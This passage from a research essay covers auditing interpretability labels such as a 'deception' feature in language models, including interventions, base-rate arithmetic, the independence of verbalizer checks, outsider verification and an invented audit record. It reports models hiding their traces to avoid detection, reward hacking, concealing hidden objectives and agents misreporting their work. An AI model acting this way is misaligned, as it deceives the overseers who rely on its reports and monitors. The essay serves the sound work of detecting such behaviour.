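
Removing the direction doesn't reveal the mistake, because it turns A into (1, −1, 1) and the output falls from 1 to 0, just as it would if the model relied on v. An auditor could find the mistake by changing one number at a time, since setting the first number in A to zero has no effect. A real model has far too many possible components to test this way, but an auditor can check whether an edit creates activations that never occur naturally. Here, both edits give the second number a value it never has otherwise.

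An auditor should also repeat the intervention with unrelated directions of the same size. Without a controlled intervention, an auditor cannot conclude that the feature contributed to the deception, even if its activity predicts deception perfectly.

Testing whether the model knew something requires a different experiment, in which the auditor changes the information available to the model. Suppose an agent reports that its tests passed. The auditor could rerun the task with and without the line of output that shows a failure, keeping everything else the same. If the feature is active only when that line is present, and the model also avoids using the part of the program that failed, the model probably had the information and acted on it. The auditor can more safely write "the model had this information and used it" than "the model knew it was lying".

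The table sets out the whole chain. "Synthesis" marks requirements that come from combining the experimental results, as opposed to a published proposal.

| Link | Record or test | What fails without it | Claims that need it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Model snapshot, layer, dictionary, index number | Any statement about this model | All | *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* for model versions; synthesis for dictionaries |
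| Origin | Explainer, prompt, passages, edits | Separating new evidence from old | Topic, and any claim that uses the label's wording | W3C; Moghaddam |
| Controls | Shuffled labels, explanation-free rules | "The label predicts activity" | Topic | Chen |
| Refutation | Near misses and rival labels | "The feature responds to deception" and not to something similar | Topic | Lamsiyah and colleagues; *Case Study* |
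| Audited setting | Known true and false reports from the same tasks | "The feature is active when the model deceives" | Conduct, cause, knowledge | *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*; synthesis for the matched tasks |
| Causal role | Interventions with controls | "The feature contributed to the deception" | Cause | Lamsiyah and colleagues |
| Corroboration | A second source with different errors | Any finding about a particular transcript | Conduct, cause, knowledge | *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*; synthesis for measuring shared errors |
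| Disclosure | Records and access that let others repeat the tests | Acceptance by anyone outside the developer | All | Nakrani for the log; synthesis for the access |

The knowledge claim also needs the experiment that changes the model's information, which is part of the synthesis.

### When deception is rare

A feature can pass all these tests and still be wrong about most of the transcripts it flags. In a hypothetical audit of 100,000 transcripts, the model deceives someone in 100. The feature flags half of the deceptive transcripts and 1% of the others. That makes 50 correct flags and 999 false ones, so only 4.8% of the flags are correct.

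The calculation is easier to extend in terms of odds:

odds after the flag = odds before × (hit rate / false alarm rate)

The odds before are 100 to 99,900, or about 0.001. The feature multiplies them by 0.5/0.01 = 50, which gives about 0.05.

Suppose reviewers then read every flagged transcript, recognise 90% of the deceptive ones, and misjudge 5% of the honest ones as deceptive. Suppose also that a second method flags 60% of all deceptive transcripts and 2% of all honest ones. Its value depends on whether its mistakes are related to the feature's. If they are unrelated, it confirms 60% of the correct flags and 2% of the false ones, so its confirmation multiplies the odds that a transcript is deceptive by 30. If they are related, it could have the same overall rates but confirm 80% of the correct flags and half of the false ones, which would multiply the odds by only 1.6.

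| Evidence | Deceptive transcripts | Honest transcripts | Share that are deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature alone | 50 | 999 | 4.8% |
| Feature and review | 45 | 50 | 47% |
| Feature and second method, separate errors | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| The same, with review | 27 | 1 | 96% |
| Feature and second method, shared errors | 40 | 500 | 7.4% |
| The same, with review | 36 | 25 | 59% |

The review figures are based on the assumption that the reviewers' mistakes are also independent of one another. They may not be if the reviewers can see the label "deception" while they read, so it is better to hide it.

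None of these steps finds the 50 deceptive transcripts that the feature didn't flag. They make up roughly one in 2,000 of the 98,951 unflagged transcripts. An auditor who read 500 unflagged transcripts at random would have a 78% chance of finding none of them, and might wrongly conclude that the feature had missed very little.

False alarm rates in practice can be higher than 1%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used activation verbalizers to check 50 transcripts of ordinary internal coding sessions for signs that the model believed it was being tested. They flagged two, but both were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Because both conversations were about evaluations, a labelled feature for evaluations would probably have been active in them too. An auditor who used that feature to confirm the verbalizer's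 results would see the two methods agree on the same false alarms.

### When is a second method independent?

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering common-cause failures, in which one fault affects several sources at once. Evidence for a feature label can have many common causes of failure. Two methods may use the same activations or learn from the same text, the same language model may have written both descriptions, or a second reviewer may already know what the first one concluded.

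Anthropic's audits have often paired feature labels with verbalizer text. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this text is a weaker check than it appears, because a description can lead to a good reconstruction of an activation without accurately describing what the activation does.

They give the example of a description with two parts. One part mentions words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the other is a claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. An auditor is mostly interested in the second part, but the list of words may be enough for the reconstructor. If someone replaced the second part with a false statement, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new wording changed the rebuilt activation, regardless of whether the statement was true.

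Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses and checking them by other means. Šekrst and Geld accept this for ordinary behaviour but object that such checks fail where they are most needed, because if a commercial model has a hidden objective, there is no known answer to check the description against.

The best reply is that researchers can test the method on cases where they know the answer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have done so. They gave an auditing agent a verbalizer and a model with a planted hidden objective. The agent could find the root cause without access to the training data, which they had not reliably seen with earlier tools. SAE features didn't reliably help in the same test. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models that conceal a secret word.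 They verbalized the difference between each model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the word for most of the models.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also have evidence that the wording matters. When Claude Opus 4.6 saw a hint that even numbers would earn a reward, it usually gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's description and turned the change into a steering direction. Steering with it produced more odd numbers than steering with a random direction. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by promoting the word "odd".

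Šekrst and Geld reply that this shows a causal connection but leaves open whether the state is a belief, an instruction or a tendency to give a certain answer. They are right, and their point counts directly against using such text as evidence for the knowledge claim. It counts less against using the text as a lead, or as support for a claim about conduct where the method has a known error rate.

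Other experiments suggest that this error rate may be high when details matter. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) had a language model choose the true account of a conversation from a set of similar false ones. Scores ranged from 0%, no better than with shuffled evidence, to 100%, a perfect ranking. With verbalizer text, the language model scored 12% for one model under study and about 25% for another, compared with 92% to 100% when it had the transcript itself.

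Denamganaï also tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which an auditor couldn't determine from the transcript. A simple linear probe could find this in the activations, but the verbalizer's text never mentioned the hint. An auditor who took that omission as evidence that the model had ignored the hint would have been wrong.

Researchers can test directly for one kind of dependence, a private code between the verbalizer and reconstructor. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small pairs on artificial data with known facts and found that the reconstruction relied on some false wording. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately, the rate of reliance on false wording fell from between 0.53 and 0.89 to between 0.08 and 0.23, while reliance on true statements persisted. Denamganaï made a similar swap for two larger models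 and found signs of a private code in only one. The text for both models failed to distinguish true accounts from similar false ones, so passing this test isn't enough.

The most useful number for an audit is the share of the feature's false alarms that the second method also flags, as in the base-rate example. An auditor can estimate it by running the second method on honest transcripts where the feature was active. A low false alarm rate on random transcripts is not a substitute.

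In the Mythos Preview episode where the model removed its traces, the "strategic manipulation" feature and the verbalizer's phrase "cleanup to avoid detection" both came from activations recorded while the model was cleaning up. Code that erases itself looks like a cover-up whatever its author intends, so both methods could have made the same mistake. Better corroboration would come from a rerun in which the researchers told the model that a separate system permanently recorded every change. This would give the model less reason to clean up if it wanted to avoid detection, but not if it wanted tidy files.

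### What can outsiders check?

When the model and dictionary are private, an outsider can check only whether a label is plausible given the published examples and whether the quoted transcript supports the conclusion.

Public access to the finished model isn't always enough to check a result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their experiment with odd and even numbers doesn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public API, because the behaviour is sensitive to sampling settings. An outsider who failed to reproduce it there couldn't tell whether the original result was wrong.

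Releasing tools for open models has been more productive. Dingeto and Denamganaï both found weaknesses in verbalizers that other researchers had released this way. Their results are a reason for caution about the method, but they don't show whether any particular description of a Claude model was right.

An outsider could test most claims without having a copy of the model's weights. For the topic claim, they would only need to submit texts and receive the feature's activity on every token. If they sent 60 near misses of their own choosing and the feature was inactive on all of them, they could be 95% confident that it responds to fewer than 5% of such texts. The developer shouldn't see the texts in advance, because it could then choose a label to fit them.

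To check the conduct claim, the outsider would also need a random sample of transcripts, including unflagged ones, with logs of what the model did. Transcripts chosen by the developer wouldn't reveal the false alarm rate or the missed cases. To check the cause claim, the outsider would need permission to request interventions, including some with control directions. Checking the knowledge claim would require reruns with changed information. A developer could offer all of this on its own computers.

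The outsider would still need to know that the answers came from the right model. Nakrani's log can store a hash of a confidential document in place of the document, and the same could work for weights and dictionaries. The developer would publish the hashes with the audit, and a visiting auditor could later recompute them from the files. Matching hashes would show that the files were the same, but not that they had produced the published activations, so the auditor would also have to recompute some of the activations.

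### A sample record

The following record is invented. It comes from an audit of an AI agent called Heron 2 and describes a feature originally labeled "deception". The auditor wanted to know how often the agent misreported its own work.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Model | Heron 2, release snapshot, with a hash of the weights |
| Feature | Layer 31, dictionary of 131,072 features with its own hash, index 4127, start token included |
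| Original label | "Deception", written by a named explainer from 20 top-activating web passages, with the prompt and passages on file |
| Current label | "Deception or confidentiality", revised by a named auditor after the first set of near misses |
| Score on 200 new passages | 0.86 with the current label, 0.51 with shuffled labels, 0.50 for the best explanation-free rule |
| Near misses for the original label | Active on 9 of 60, all 9 about openly keeping something confidential |
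| Near misses for the current label | Active on 2 of 60 new passages |
| Audited setting | Active in 50 of 100 false reports and 10 of 1,000 accurate reports on the same tasks, with the threshold fixed beforehand |
| Probe on the raw activations | Flagged 70 of the same false reports and 10 of the accurate ones |
| Causal test | In 200 reruns each, 82 false reports with the feature intact, 80 with it removed, 81 with a random direction removed |
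| Knowledge test | Not done |
| Second source | Computer logs, compared with the reports by reviewers who could not see the label |
| Audit result | 58 of 5,000 transcripts flagged, 9 of them with false reports; 1 false report in 500 random unflagged transcripts |
| Outside check | An outsider tested 100 texts of their own and confirmed both hashes on site |
| Expiry | Any change to the model or dictionary |

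The auditor needs the 1,000 accurate reports because false alarms have a large effect when deception is rare. If the auditor had used only 100 and found one false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could have been above 5%. With 10 false alarms in 1,000 reports, it is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%.

This record would permit some wording for the topic, conduct and cause claims, but none for the knowledge claim.

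| Claim | Permitted wording | Wording the record does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | "The feature responds to text about deception or confidentiality." | "This is the model's deception feature." |
| Conduct | "The feature was active in about half of the false reports we tested and about 1% of the accurate ones." | "The model deceived users in 58 transcripts." |
| Cause | "Removing the feature did not measurably reduce false reports." | "The feature makes the model misreport its work." |
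| Knowledge | None | "The model knew that its reports were false." |

The auditor could also write that the logs showed nine false reports among the flagged transcripts and one in the random sample. It would be wrong to give ten as the total, because one false report in a sample of 500 suggests about ten among the 4,942 unflagged transcripts, and a sample of that size can't rule out more than 50.

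The finding that nine reports were false would hold even if the label were completely wrong, because the evidence for it comes from the logs. The auditor used the feature only to find the reports.
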